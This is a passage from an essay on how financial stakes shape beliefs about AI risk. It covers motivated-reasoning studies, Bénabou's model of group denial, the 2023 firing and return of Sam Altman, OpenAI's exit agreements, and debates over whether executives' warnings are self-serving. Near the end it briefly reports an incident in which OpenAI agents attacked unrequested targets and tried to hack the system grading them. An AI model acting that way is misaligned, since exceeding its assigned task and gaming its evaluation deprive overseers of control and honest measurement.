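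Debaters with more years of practice were less biased about facts, with a gap of 4 points compared with about 10 among the less experienced, but the two groups were equally biased about how strong their side's case was. The tournament judges predicted the bias quite well, which fits the bias blind spot, people's tendency to see bias more readily in others than in themselves.

These effects were only about a fifth as large as the average in laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggested that laboratory researchers may choose topics that leave much room for bias, and that journals may favour striking results. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to skilled people in real settings, though the effect may be larger in founders, who have years to persuade themselves rather than a debater's 15 minutes.

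The experiment also tested Caplan's idea that people are less biased when bias costs them more money. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 did not change the gap in factual beliefs. It appeared to cut the gap in confidence from 9 points to 5, but that could have been chance. These results are only weak evidence against Caplan, because debaters still lost little money by being biased. Compared with the tournament judges, who had no side to defend, they lost about €0.19 per question with the small prize and €2 with the large one.

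Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side earned higher scores. Sincere belief may therefore make people more persuasive, which can help a founder raise money, whether or not the belief also brings comfort.

### Mortgage managers who bought houses

The American housing crash of 2007–2009 provides evidence about people with real money at stake. Securitisation managers bundled home loans into securities, or bought such securities for investors, and many people later suspected they had known a crash was coming. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) examined what these managers had done with their own homes in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*. A manager who foresaw a crash and kept quiet to protect his bonus should at least have avoided buying more property for himself.

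The study took 400 managers from the attendance list of the industry's main conference in 2006 and traced their property dealings in public records. For comparison, it also traced 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practise property law. The analysts were the most important comparison group because they worked for similar firms and had also enjoyed good years. The table adds up the yearly rates for 2004 to 2006, when prices were rising fastest.

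| Group | Second or more expensive homes bought, per 100 homeowners | Homes sold without replacement, per 100 homeowners |
|---|---|---|
| Securitisation managers | 29 | 9 |
| Stock analysts | 22 | 13 |
| Lawyers | 20 | 11 |

The managers bought more homes and sold fewer. After adjustment for age and for how many people already owned several homes, the gap between the managers' and analysts' purchases was clearest in 2005, while the gap between the managers' and lawyers' purchases was too small to rule out chance. The managers' timing also cost them money. Cheng and colleagues compared each person's returns with what he would have earned by keeping the homes he owned at the start of 2000. By the end of 2010, trading had reduced the managers' returns by 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts'.

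Managers at the firms that issued the securities did about 6 points worse with their own homes than managers who worked for investors. The sellers were therefore, if anything, more mistaken about housing than the buyers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the sellers knew the whole market would fall and kept quiet.

But a manager could be sincere about the market and dishonest about a product. E-mails disclosed in lawsuits show people in the business calling particular mortgage securities garbage. The managers weren't subprime borrowers (borrowers with poor credit) themselves, so their houses are evidence of what they expected of housing in general, but very weak evidence of what they thought of the loans they packaged. An AI engineer could similarly know that a particular model is badly flawed and still sincerely believe that AI as a whole will turn out well.

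Cheng and colleagues also could not see the managers' other investments, some of which might have offset a fall in house prices. The managers' incomes had risen, from an average of about $246,000 among those who bought homes in 2000–2003 to $339,000 among those who bought in 2004–2006. That could explain some of the extra buying, but the managers did not buy more cautiously relative to income than the other groups, and in 2007 and 2008 they sold many of the homes they had recently bought.

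### How denial spreads through a group

Bénabou's model shows why colleagues may not correct a manager's wishful thinking. The model doesn't assume that people copy one another or that anybody has private information.

Each member of a group decides whether to press on with a shared venture or stop. His eventual result is

θ × [αe + (1 − α)E].

Here e is 1 if he presses on and 0 if he stops, E is the share of the others who press on, and α is the weight of his own choice. The value θ is positive if the venture is sound and negative if it is not. Everyone sees the same news about θ. When the news is bad, each person can face it and stop, or explain it away and press on. While he waits for the result, he also feels hope or dread in proportion to what he expects.

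Suppose five partners share a venture equally, so α is 0.2 and each partner's result is θ times the share of the five who press on. If all five press on, each gains $1 million if the venture is sound and loses $1 million if it is not. Pressing on costs a partner $100,000 in effort. The venture had an 80% chance of being sound, but then a clear warning arrives that it is not. While a partner waits for the result, each dollar he expects to gain or lose is worth 25 cents to him in hope or dread. The table shows how one partner fares after the warning, using invented numbers that satisfy the model's conditions.

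| Other four | This partner | Effort | Hope or dread | Final result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face the news | Faces it | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Face the news | Denies it | −$100,000 | +$250,000 | −$200,000 | −$50,000 |
| Deny it | Faces it | $0 | −$200,000 | −$800,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Deny it | Denies it | −$100,000 | +$150,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$950,000 |

If the others accept the bad news, he does best to accept it too, because denial would leave him $50,000 worse off. If they deny it, he is $50,000 better off joining them. His four partners will then lose him $800,000 by pressing on, whatever he does, and if he accepted the news he would also dread the loss. Denial would replace that dread with hope, a change worth $350,000 to him, while pressing on himself would cost him only another $300,000.

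Either pattern can therefore sustain itself, though universal denial leaves each partner $950,000 worse off than universal realism.

The hope is worth less in the last row because a habitual denier is partly aware that he ignores bad news. When he remembers only good news, he cannot be sure that there was no bad news, so he goes back to the original 80%. A partner who normally acknowledges bad news trusts his good impression completely.

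With θH for the value of a sound venture, θL for that of an unsound one and π for the original chance that it is sound, Bénabou showed that both patterns are possible for some strengths of hope and dread if

(1 − π)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL).

The right-hand side is the harm one member suffers from other people's denial. In the example it is $800,000, while the left-hand side is $400,000. Both patterns can then persist if a dollar of expected gain or loss is worth between about 21 and 30 cents in feeling. Below that range everyone accepts the news, and above it everyone denies it.

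Bénabou found that denial spreads only when it hurts others. If persisting after bad news still helps the group, as when a sports team keeps trying in a difficult match, other people's optimism makes the news less bad and so easier to face. He also found that denial is more likely when members cannot easily leave and their fortunes depend heavily on one another. In a hierarchy, denial passes downwards because a leader's mistakes affect subordinates more than their mistakes affect the leader. Employees of the energy company Enron kept an average of 58% of their pension portfolios in its shares. Most never moved the money out before the company collapsed, although they could have done so at nearly any point.

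The Enron case is consistent with the model but does not confirm it, since loyalty or ignorance would look the same. Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm or market. AI companies meet some of his conditions. Their staff hold much of their wealth in one company, and if the technology is dangerous, each rival that keeps developing it makes the outlook worse for everybody. Yet Altman and Amodei have both warned publicly about the danger, so outright denial has not prevailed among the companies' leaders. Their denial could take a narrower form, such as each company's confidence that it is the careful one.

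### The objection from different starting beliefs

People who disagree about new evidence may have started from different beliefs. Kunda called this the most damaging criticism of the early research, and Tappin, Pennycook and Rand made a similar objection in 2020 to studies of political reasoning. Even a perfect reasoner with no preferred conclusion will doubt a surprising result more than an expected one.

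Suppose a test flags 80% of dangerous models and mistakenly flags 20% of safe ones, and it flags a new model. Someone who thought beforehand that the model had a 5% chance of being dangerous should now put the chance at about 17%, and someone who started at 50% should now put it at 80%. The first person still thinks the model is probably safe and has good reason to look for faults in the test, but the second may see that search as an excuse.

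The objection matters especially for AI because people choose whether to take a financial stake in it. Someone who expects AI to go well is more likely to join an AI company or buy its shares, so shareholders would be more optimistic than the public even if owning shares had never changed anyone's mind.

The objection does not apply to the lawsuit and debating experiments. Sides were assigned at random, so the two sides began with the same beliefs on average, and Schwardmann and colleagues confirmed this in their first survey. The study of securitisation managers is open to the objection, because optimists about housing may have gone into the mortgage business. Cheng and colleagues also allowed that even a rational reading of everything the managers knew might not have revealed the bubble. Their study is therefore good evidence that the managers were sincere, but much weaker evidence that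 their jobs caused their mistaken beliefs.

Even when debaters are randomly assigned a side, a shift in their beliefs towards that side does not prove that wishful thinking caused it. A debater who spends 15 minutes looking for arguments on one side may be swayed by them because he forgets how one-sided his search was. Schwardmann and colleagues found signs of this. A listener has the same reason for caution either way, but the remedy might differ, since someone who has only searched for arguments on one side could be made to search for arguments on the other.

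Some experiments come closer to a financial stake. Mayraz assigned people to be buyers or sellers at a future price and paid them for predicting it accurately. According to Bénabou, their predictions varied with what they stood to gain, though they had nobody to persuade. Chen and Gesche ran an experiment with 99 participants, which Schwardmann and colleagues included in their comparison. A commission for recommending an investment made advisers 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves. Outside the laboratory, Di Tella and colleagues studied squatters who received legal title to their land more or less by chance, and found that the new owners became more favourable to free markets.

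Given these results, owning part of an AI company probably changes how dangerous some people think AI is. But the results don't show how much of a particular executive's optimism came from owning shares and how much of it led him to acquire them.

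## The firing and return of Sam Altman at OpenAI

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, and by the following Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back. In between, the investors, executives and employees who owned part of the company had to choose a side. Several later had to explain their choice under oath, because Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival, sued the company in 2024. The case came to trial in April 2026, and the testimony makes it possible to compare what people with a stake in OpenAI knew about Altman with what they did.

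### What the directors knew

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2023 a for-profit company did most of the work, but the nonprofit's board still controlled that company and had a duty to the mission of making AI benefit humanity. Altman sat on the board with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The three independent directors were AI policy researcher Helen Toner, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora. None of the three owned shares in OpenAI.

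Some of the directors' complaints about Altman concerned the deployment safety board, an internal panel that reviewed new models before release. In late 2022, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article by Keach Hagey, Altman told the directors that the panel had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, OpenAI's next model. Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one. Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India before the panel had cleared it, and nobody told the directors. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) lists the Indian release among the red flags that led to the firing.

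Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had a similar complaint. She testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's legal department had exempted a new model from the panel's review (Peters, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

These lapses mattered to the directors because a part-time board has to rely on the chief executive to tell it whether safety checks took place. Nobody has claimed that the lapses hurt anyone. Toner testified that the firing had no single cause, and spoke of a "pattern of behavior" that involved Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

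Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, which records his questioning by lawyers in October 2025. He was waiting until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. The independent directors asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever thought the directors should fire Altman. He did not show Altman the memo because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions disappear.

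The memo had weaknesses. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. It repeated her account of why Altman had left Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm he once ran. She had heard this from another executive, whom Sutskever did not ask about it. He also did not ask OpenAI's lawyer whether Altman had misreported the lawyer's opinion about the safety review. Sutskever recalled no discussion among the directors about interviewing the people the memo named. When a lawyer asked why he had not spoken to them himself, he said it hadn't occurred to him.

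The directors also had interests of their own, though not in OpenAI's shares. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. McCauley testified that Altman had lied to another director about McCauley's position on removing Toner. Toner therefore had her own seat to protect when she voted. D'Angelo's company ran a chatbot service that used OpenAI's models and partly competed with ChatGPT. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a foundation linked to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. None of this proves that the directors judged Altman unfairly.

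### Five days in November

When the board fired Altman, Thrive Capital, a New York investment firm, was about to lead a large tender offer, in which employees and early holders of a private company can sell shares to investors. The price valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its valuation at the start of the year. An employee whose shares were worth $2 million at the new price would have had about $670,000 at the old one, and employees of private companies have few chances to sell their shares.

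| Party | What it could lose | What it knew of the complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo | board seats and reputation, but no shares | the memo, and their own dealings with Altman |
| Sutskever | shares and his post | wrote the memo |
| Murati | her post and, presumably, shares | supplied most of the memo's screenshots |
| Microsoft | its investment, and the models behind its AI products | little beyond the public announcement |
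| Thrive | its planned purchase and existing holding | little beyond the public announcement |
| Other employees | shares they were about to sell, and their jobs | the announcement, and what Altman and Brockman told them |

On Friday, the directors fired Altman on a video call and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman from the board. Brockman resigned from the company that evening. Microsoft heard the news only shortly before the public did. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

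On Saturday, the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this outcome would be inconsistent with the company's mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that it would be consistent, and he disagreed with her. That weekend the directors also spoke to Dario and Daniela Amodei about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal and recalled the other directors as much more supportive. The talks soon ended because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

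Meanwhile, the board heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them about an "evil coup", according to McCauley's testimony in Piedmont Exedra. Investors began working for Altman's return. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* (*New Yorker*, April 2026) that Thrive suspended its purchase and indicated that it would go ahead only if Altman came back.

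On Sunday, talks about Altman's return failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft. According to Courthouse News, Nadella later testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors and feared a mass departure. He also wanted to stop the two men from founding a new company or going to Google or Musk.

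On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. The signers included Murati and Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the firing.

Late on Tuesday night, the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board. D'Angelo kept his seat, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Sutskever, who had lost his seat, wrote the next day, "There exists no sentence in any language that conveys how happy I am" (Mollman, 2023).

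### What money explains

Nadella was open about Microsoft's interest, testifying that a mass departure would have been "bad for OpenAI, and obviously bad for Microsoft", as quoted by The American Bazaar. An account of the trial in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* called him instrumental in Altman's reinstatement and in the choice of the new board. Microsoft did very well out of the recovery, and by October 2025 its 27% stake was worth around $135 billion, according to People Matters.

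But Microsoft needed Altman's team more than it needed OpenAI. Microsoft's shares fell by about 1.7% on the Friday, then closed at a record high on the Monday after it announced it was hiring him. Its job offers to OpenAI's employees protected it if OpenAI collapsed, but also made it easier for OpenAI to collapse by giving those employees somewhere to go.

Thrive's condition gave employees a financial reason to want Altman back, whether or not they trusted him. The sale went through early in 2024. Money could also explain why people who had complained about Altman in private stopped doing so. In The Verge's interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* (2026), Farrow said that people who had voiced urgent concerns "folded like napkins" when they saw that Altman was winning, because they wanted a share of the profits. But he seems to have inferred that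 motive largely from the timing, and fear for the company would have led them to stop at the same point.

The staff letter is weaker evidence of greed than it appears, because a mass move to Microsoft would have wiped out most of the value of the OpenAI shares that employees supposedly wanted to protect. Signing still made financial sense for employees who expected the directors to give in, or who expected their colleagues to leave regardless, which is the coordination problem described earlier.

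### What the investors had not heard

Many investors supported Altman without knowing why the directors had fired him. According to Farrow, Nadella asked Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, what had happened, and Hoffman called around but could not find out. Investors looked for the kind of offence that usually explains a sudden dismissal, such as embezzlement or a sex crime. The directors' complaint was a long series of smaller deceptions, which they thought more serious in someone who controlled a dangerous technology. This was hard to explain in a short announcement, and the directors made little attempt to do so. Farrow said they had received legal advice that some of them now admit was bad, and that they stopped taking calls.

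Several investors have since told Farrow that they would have been more worried if they had known about all the complaints. One prominent investor gave Altman the benefit of the doubt in 2023 but now thinks he has not changed. These accounts are plausible, since Nadella described the same lack of disclosure under oath. However, it is also easier for investors to say they weren't told than to admit that they knew and wanted the money.

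Murati had supplied the screenshots and Sutskever had written the memo, so ignorance cannot explain why they signed the letter. The three independent directors had read the same memo, owned no shares, and held out until Tuesday. The stake theory would predict this pattern, but it involves only five people. Murati and Sutskever also worked at OpenAI every day and could see how angry their colleagues were, so their shares were not the only difference between them and the independent directors.

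If missing information had been the main reason for supporting Altman, that support should have weakened once the information came out. By the spring of 2026 anyone could read the complaints in detail, and Altman was still in charge of a company valued at $852 billion that was preparing to sell shares to the public. But removing him then would have put far more money at risk than in 2023, so some investors may have changed their opinion of him without wanting him gone. A clear explanation on the first Friday, when hardly anyone had committed to a side, might have persuaded some employees not to sign the letter.

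### Whether OpenAI would have collapsed

Murati gave a different reason for wanting Altman back. She testified that he created chaos, undermined her and was at times deceptive, according to Bensinger and Babu (2026). But she wanted him to stay as chief executive because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever also said he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed.

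About nine in ten OpenAI employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft was ready to hire them. Nadella called the board's handling of the affair "amateur city", a criticism that might be expected given his interests. But Sutskever, who had wanted Altman gone, also thought the process was rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. Farrow, one of Altman's more persistent critics, agreed that the board had badly mishandled the affair.

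The prediction that OpenAI would collapse was probably right, but it was partly tied to people's financial stakes. The company was close to collapse because its employees were threatening to leave, and the suspended share sale gave them one reason to make that threat. Employees who signed the letter threatening to leave because they feared a collapse also made one more likely.

By Monday even someone who cared only about safety had a reason to want Altman back at OpenAI. On Friday the choice had been between OpenAI under Altman and OpenAI under someone else. After Microsoft's offer, he was likely to lead many of the same researchers whatever the board did, and at Microsoft no nonprofit board could have fired him. Removing him from OpenAI would no longer have reduced the danger much, and might have increased it, so q in the threshold formula had fallen to around zero or below. Someone could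 therefore think Altman unfit to lead and still sign, which makes the 700 signatures very poor evidence of how dangerous the signers thought AI was, or of how far they trusted him with it.

Toner's reported remark on Saturday implied that OpenAI's mission might sometimes require the company's destruction. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but that these were not among them. Toner had no shares to lose, so she could consider the possibility more freely, but she would also have borne little of the financial loss if she had been wrong.

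### Sutskever's vote and Altman's missing shares

Sutskever's first vote is hard to reconcile with the idea that a large stake makes people favour continuity. Court papers unsealed early in 2026 reportedly valued his vested (already earned) shares at $4 billion when he voted to fire Altman. That figure looks odd beside his later testimony, reported by Reuters, that his stake was worth about $5 billion in November 2025, by which time OpenAI's valuation had risen almost sixfold. Even if the shares were worth only a tenth of $4 billion at the time of the vote, he had far more to lose than an ordinary employee. Yet he spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman, whose leadership supported the shares' value.

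Sutskever's vote to remove Altman makes more sense if he misjudged how much value OpenAI would lose. He did not expect employees to react strongly, so he may have thought the company would be worth nearly as much without Altman. Even a modest worry about Altman would then have been enough to justify removing him. Once the staff threatened to leave, the likely loss became enormous, and Sutskever changed sides within three days of the firing.

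He testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity, and his lawyer instructed him not to say what it had been worth. He may well have been telling the truth. Either a wish to save his shares or a wish to save the company would have led him to sign the letter, and he might not know how much each contributed.

Altman presents the opposite difficulty, because he fought hard to keep control of OpenAI but owned none of it directly. He told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in the company. The Mendocino Voice reported that Musk's lawyer attacked that statement at the trial because Altman had not disclosed an indirect interest. Altman has also invested in many other companies, some of which stood to gain from dealings with OpenAI. Still, his wealth appears to have depended on OpenAI much less directly than Sutskever's did.

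Altman's job, fame and influence over governments depended on OpenAI. One can defend the stake theory by counting these interests too, as Thompson's definition of a conflict of interest allows. But almost everyone involved, including Toner, had a job or reputation at risk. If all such interests count equally, the theory cannot predict what anyone will choose, because it can explain any choice after the fact.

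Farrow's reporting also bears on whether Altman knew he was misleading people. Sue Yoon, a former director, said he could convince himself of his own changing sales pitches. Altman blames a tendency to please people and avoid conflict, which he says he is moving past. If Yoon is right, he may have believed some of his false assurances when he gave them, much as debaters come to believe the side they are assigned. Sutskever's memo could not settle this, because it recorded only what Altman had told different people. The difference would have mattered little to a director trying to find out whether a safety review had taken place.

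### A review without a written report

Toner and McCauley agreed to leave only if there was an investigation. OpenAI hired WilmerHale, a large law firm that had investigated the collapses of Enron and WorldCom. Taylor and Summers, whom Farrow described as directors Altman had helped to install, oversaw the work.

In March 2024, OpenAI announced the results of the law firm WilmerHale's review of the firing. WilmerHale had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. It found that the firing arose from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not made his removal necessary.

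Farrow confirmed that WilmerHale produced no written report and delivered its findings only in oral briefings. The public received a press release of about 800 words, whereas the firm's reports on Enron and WorldCom had run to hundreds of pages. Altman told Farrow he believed that everyone who joined the board later had also been briefed. A person with direct knowledge called this a lie, though Farrow acknowledged that Altman might have been misinformed.

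Taylor and Summers defended the review in *The Economist* in May 2024, after Toner and McCauley had criticised OpenAI there. They cited the number of documents and interviews it covered, and wrote that WilmerHale had rejected the idea that any safety concern required replacing Altman. Statements by people outside Altman's camp give them some support. Shear, whom the old board had chosen, said in November 2023 that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt Taylor's and Summers's independence, although he felt too far removed to judge the investigation.

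WilmerHale found that the firing arose from a loss of trust, but a loss of trust can have a great deal to do with safety. If a chief executive told the board that a safety panel had approved a product, and the directors discovered that it had not, they might think the product harmless and still fire him because they could no longer believe what he told them about safety. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing at a time when "the stakes" for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

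A written report could have set out whether Altman misled the directors about the safety panel and how WilmerHale checked. Companies can have good reasons not to produce one, such as protecting witnesses or keeping material from opponents in court. But without one, outsiders have only a summary from a company that would have lost a lot if the findings had been worse.

### What the jury did not decide

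Musk sued, claiming that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had betrayed the charity to which he had given $38 million. He sought the removal of Altman and Brockman, and $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft for OpenAI's charitable arm. He did not sue over the firing, but his lawyers brought up the events of 2023 to attack Altman's credibility, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described.

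On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had missed a three-year limit, according to Fortune (2026). The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said that substantial evidence supported the finding and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot", Fortune reported. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

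The verdict therefore leaves open whether OpenAI broke its founding promises. The jury also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped it do so, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. It did not consider OpenAI's argument that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival. It made no finding on whether Altman had lied to his colleagues or whether the board had been right to fire him, so OpenAI's win is not evidence for or against Altman's honesty.

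Every important witness had some interest in the outcome, so the testimony has to be judged on its own merits. Altman, who said "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson", had the most to lose. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats when he returned. Murati now runs her own AI start-up. Field, in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, thought the evidence she produced mostly made her own story more confusing.

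Sutskever leads a rival company, but in May 2026 he still held about $7 billion in OpenAI shares, and he had said in his deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Yet he confirmed in open court that he had accused its chief executive of persistent lying. A witness who mainly wanted to protect his money would have had good reason to soften that accusation. His first-hand accounts, such as Altman telling him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run, deserve more weight than what he had only heard from Murati.

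### Shares in exchange for silence

Former employees might have told investors more about Altman, but OpenAI had given many of them a financial reason not to. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that the company had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it. If they refused to sign the agreement, or signed and later broke it, they could lose their vested equity. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed.

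The employee in the earlier example, with $2 million in shares, would have lost $800,000 if Altman's departure had cut their value by 40%. Under the exit agreement, he could have lost the full $2 million for a single critical remark. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from tender offers, which might leave them with shares they had no practical way to sell.

Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. *Vox* then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity, though his signature does not prove that he had read the clause. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual. In June, CNBC reported that OpenAI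 would also let former employees take part in tender offers on the same terms as current staff.

The threat could keep former employees quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out. Few of them criticised the company before May 2024, but this was very weak evidence that all was well, because even someone with serious worries had good reason to say nothing if they had millions of dollars in vested shares.

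## Reasons to exaggerate risk, and warnings that cost the speaker

OpenAI's exit agreements gave former employees a financial reason to keep quiet about danger. By September 2026, however, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had both said that the most advanced models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing (Associated Press, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). These warnings are surprising if a financial stake leads people to play danger down, and critics asked what the two men had to gain.

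### How alarm could pay

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, described and rejected three versions of the suspicion. In one, the warnings are advertising, because an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of doing a company's paperwork. In another, they distract people from harms that AI already causes. In the most popular version, the companies want regulation that leaves the market to a few large firms.

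Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made the argument about distraction to the Associated Press, saying that the companies were more comfortable discussing unproven threats than data centres' environmental effects, mass surveillance or AI in warfare. She pointed out that armed forces already use AI systems to kill people.

The best-known version of the argument about regulation is in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He borrowed an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who noticed that Baptists and bootleggers both had reasons to support bans on selling alcohol. Baptists thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers made money when the legal shops closed. Andreessen's Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and his bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if the government protected them from start-ups and free,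 openly published models. He also counted people who earn a living by spreading alarm as bootleggers.

In this version, a sincere campaigner can help a cynical company get the law it wants, so nobody has to lie about the danger. The law can also hurt competitors without mentioning them. If every developer had to spend $20 million a year on audits, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half.

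A company may also gain influence over its regulator, which is called regulatory capture. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airline in 40 years. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026), Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said AI companies might not need a law to block smaller rivals, because they could present themselves as the safest choice for investors and suppliers.

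Andreessen had financial interests too, and they gave him reasons to take either side. His firm invests in many start-ups that regulation would burden, but it also owns part of OpenAI, which would be worth more if the government kept competitors out.

### Did the worry come from the companies?

Alexander first argued that experts outside the big companies worry just as much as those inside. He cited a survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Both began campaigning about the danger in 2023. Alexander wrote that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak out.

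He also listed people who gave up money to issue warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, probably gave up millions too. These warnings are hard to explain as attempts to raise share prices.

Resignations over danger are less useful for showing how worried former employees are in general, because people who resign for that reason are likely to be among the most worried. Leaving can also bring rewards. Umoh observed that the longer someone has worked on a technology he later calls dangerous, the harder it is to separate principled dissent from a wish for absolution. An exception to Alexander's list is Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't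 worried. His case fits the claim that a financial stake makes people more reassuring about risk, though he was dismissing such fears long before he founded the company.

In July 2026, 1,386 current employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signers gave up little, because it asked for an option to slow down later. Still, a plot by executives to exaggerate the risk would not explain why so many employees and outsiders agreed with them. Executives could also share the worry and exploit it.

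### What Amodei thought before he had a company

Alexander's second argument is that the leaders gave the same warnings before they founded their AI companies. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he took part in a discussion of how to respond to the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they could be made to cooperate. Altman wrote in early 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

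Amodei became worried in 2013, years before he received his shares, so the shares can't have caused his worry. He was also interested in cooperation between companies before Anthropic existed. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to OpenAI's executives. According to Hedley, Greg Brockman kept asking how OpenAI would raise more money and win. This history is good evidence that Amodei didn't invent either the danger or his preferred remedy to sell shares.

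It leaves open whether the stake affected other beliefs he formed later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that he founded Anthropic because he believed its existence could lower the total risk from AI, and that its example influences other companies more strongly when it leads the field. Both beliefs could be true, but they are the ones his stake would give him most reason to hold, because they make Anthropic's commercial success look like a contribution to safety.

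Amodei's views on slowing down have changed as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the first of the two essays, he said that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He supports one now that models are stronger. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes Anthropic as having gone from trying to catch up to winning the race over the same period. A freeze in 2023 would have kept the company behind its rivals, while a freeze today might preserve its lead. Amodei's technical explanation is plausible, but self-interest would have produced the same change.

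### Would such a plot be foolish?

Alexander's third argument is that plots of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". That depends on which plot one has in mind.

The warnings are odd advertising, because customers want a powerful AI but not one that disobeys them. One of Amodei's two main reasons for slowing down was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the system that graded their work. A customer who read about it might well trust AI agents less. If danger attracted investors, Anthropic would have had reason to emphasise it in its registration statement, but Mowshowitz found that the filing played it down. Amodei's example did embarrass a competitor, though he added that Anthropic and others had had similar, less severe incidents.

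The same example counts against the distraction theory, because hacking by AI agents is one of the present problems that the warnings supposedly distract people from. Shoker's complaint, however, doesn't depend on anyone intending to distract. Lawmakers have limited time, and even a sincere warning about extinction could leave them less time for military AI.

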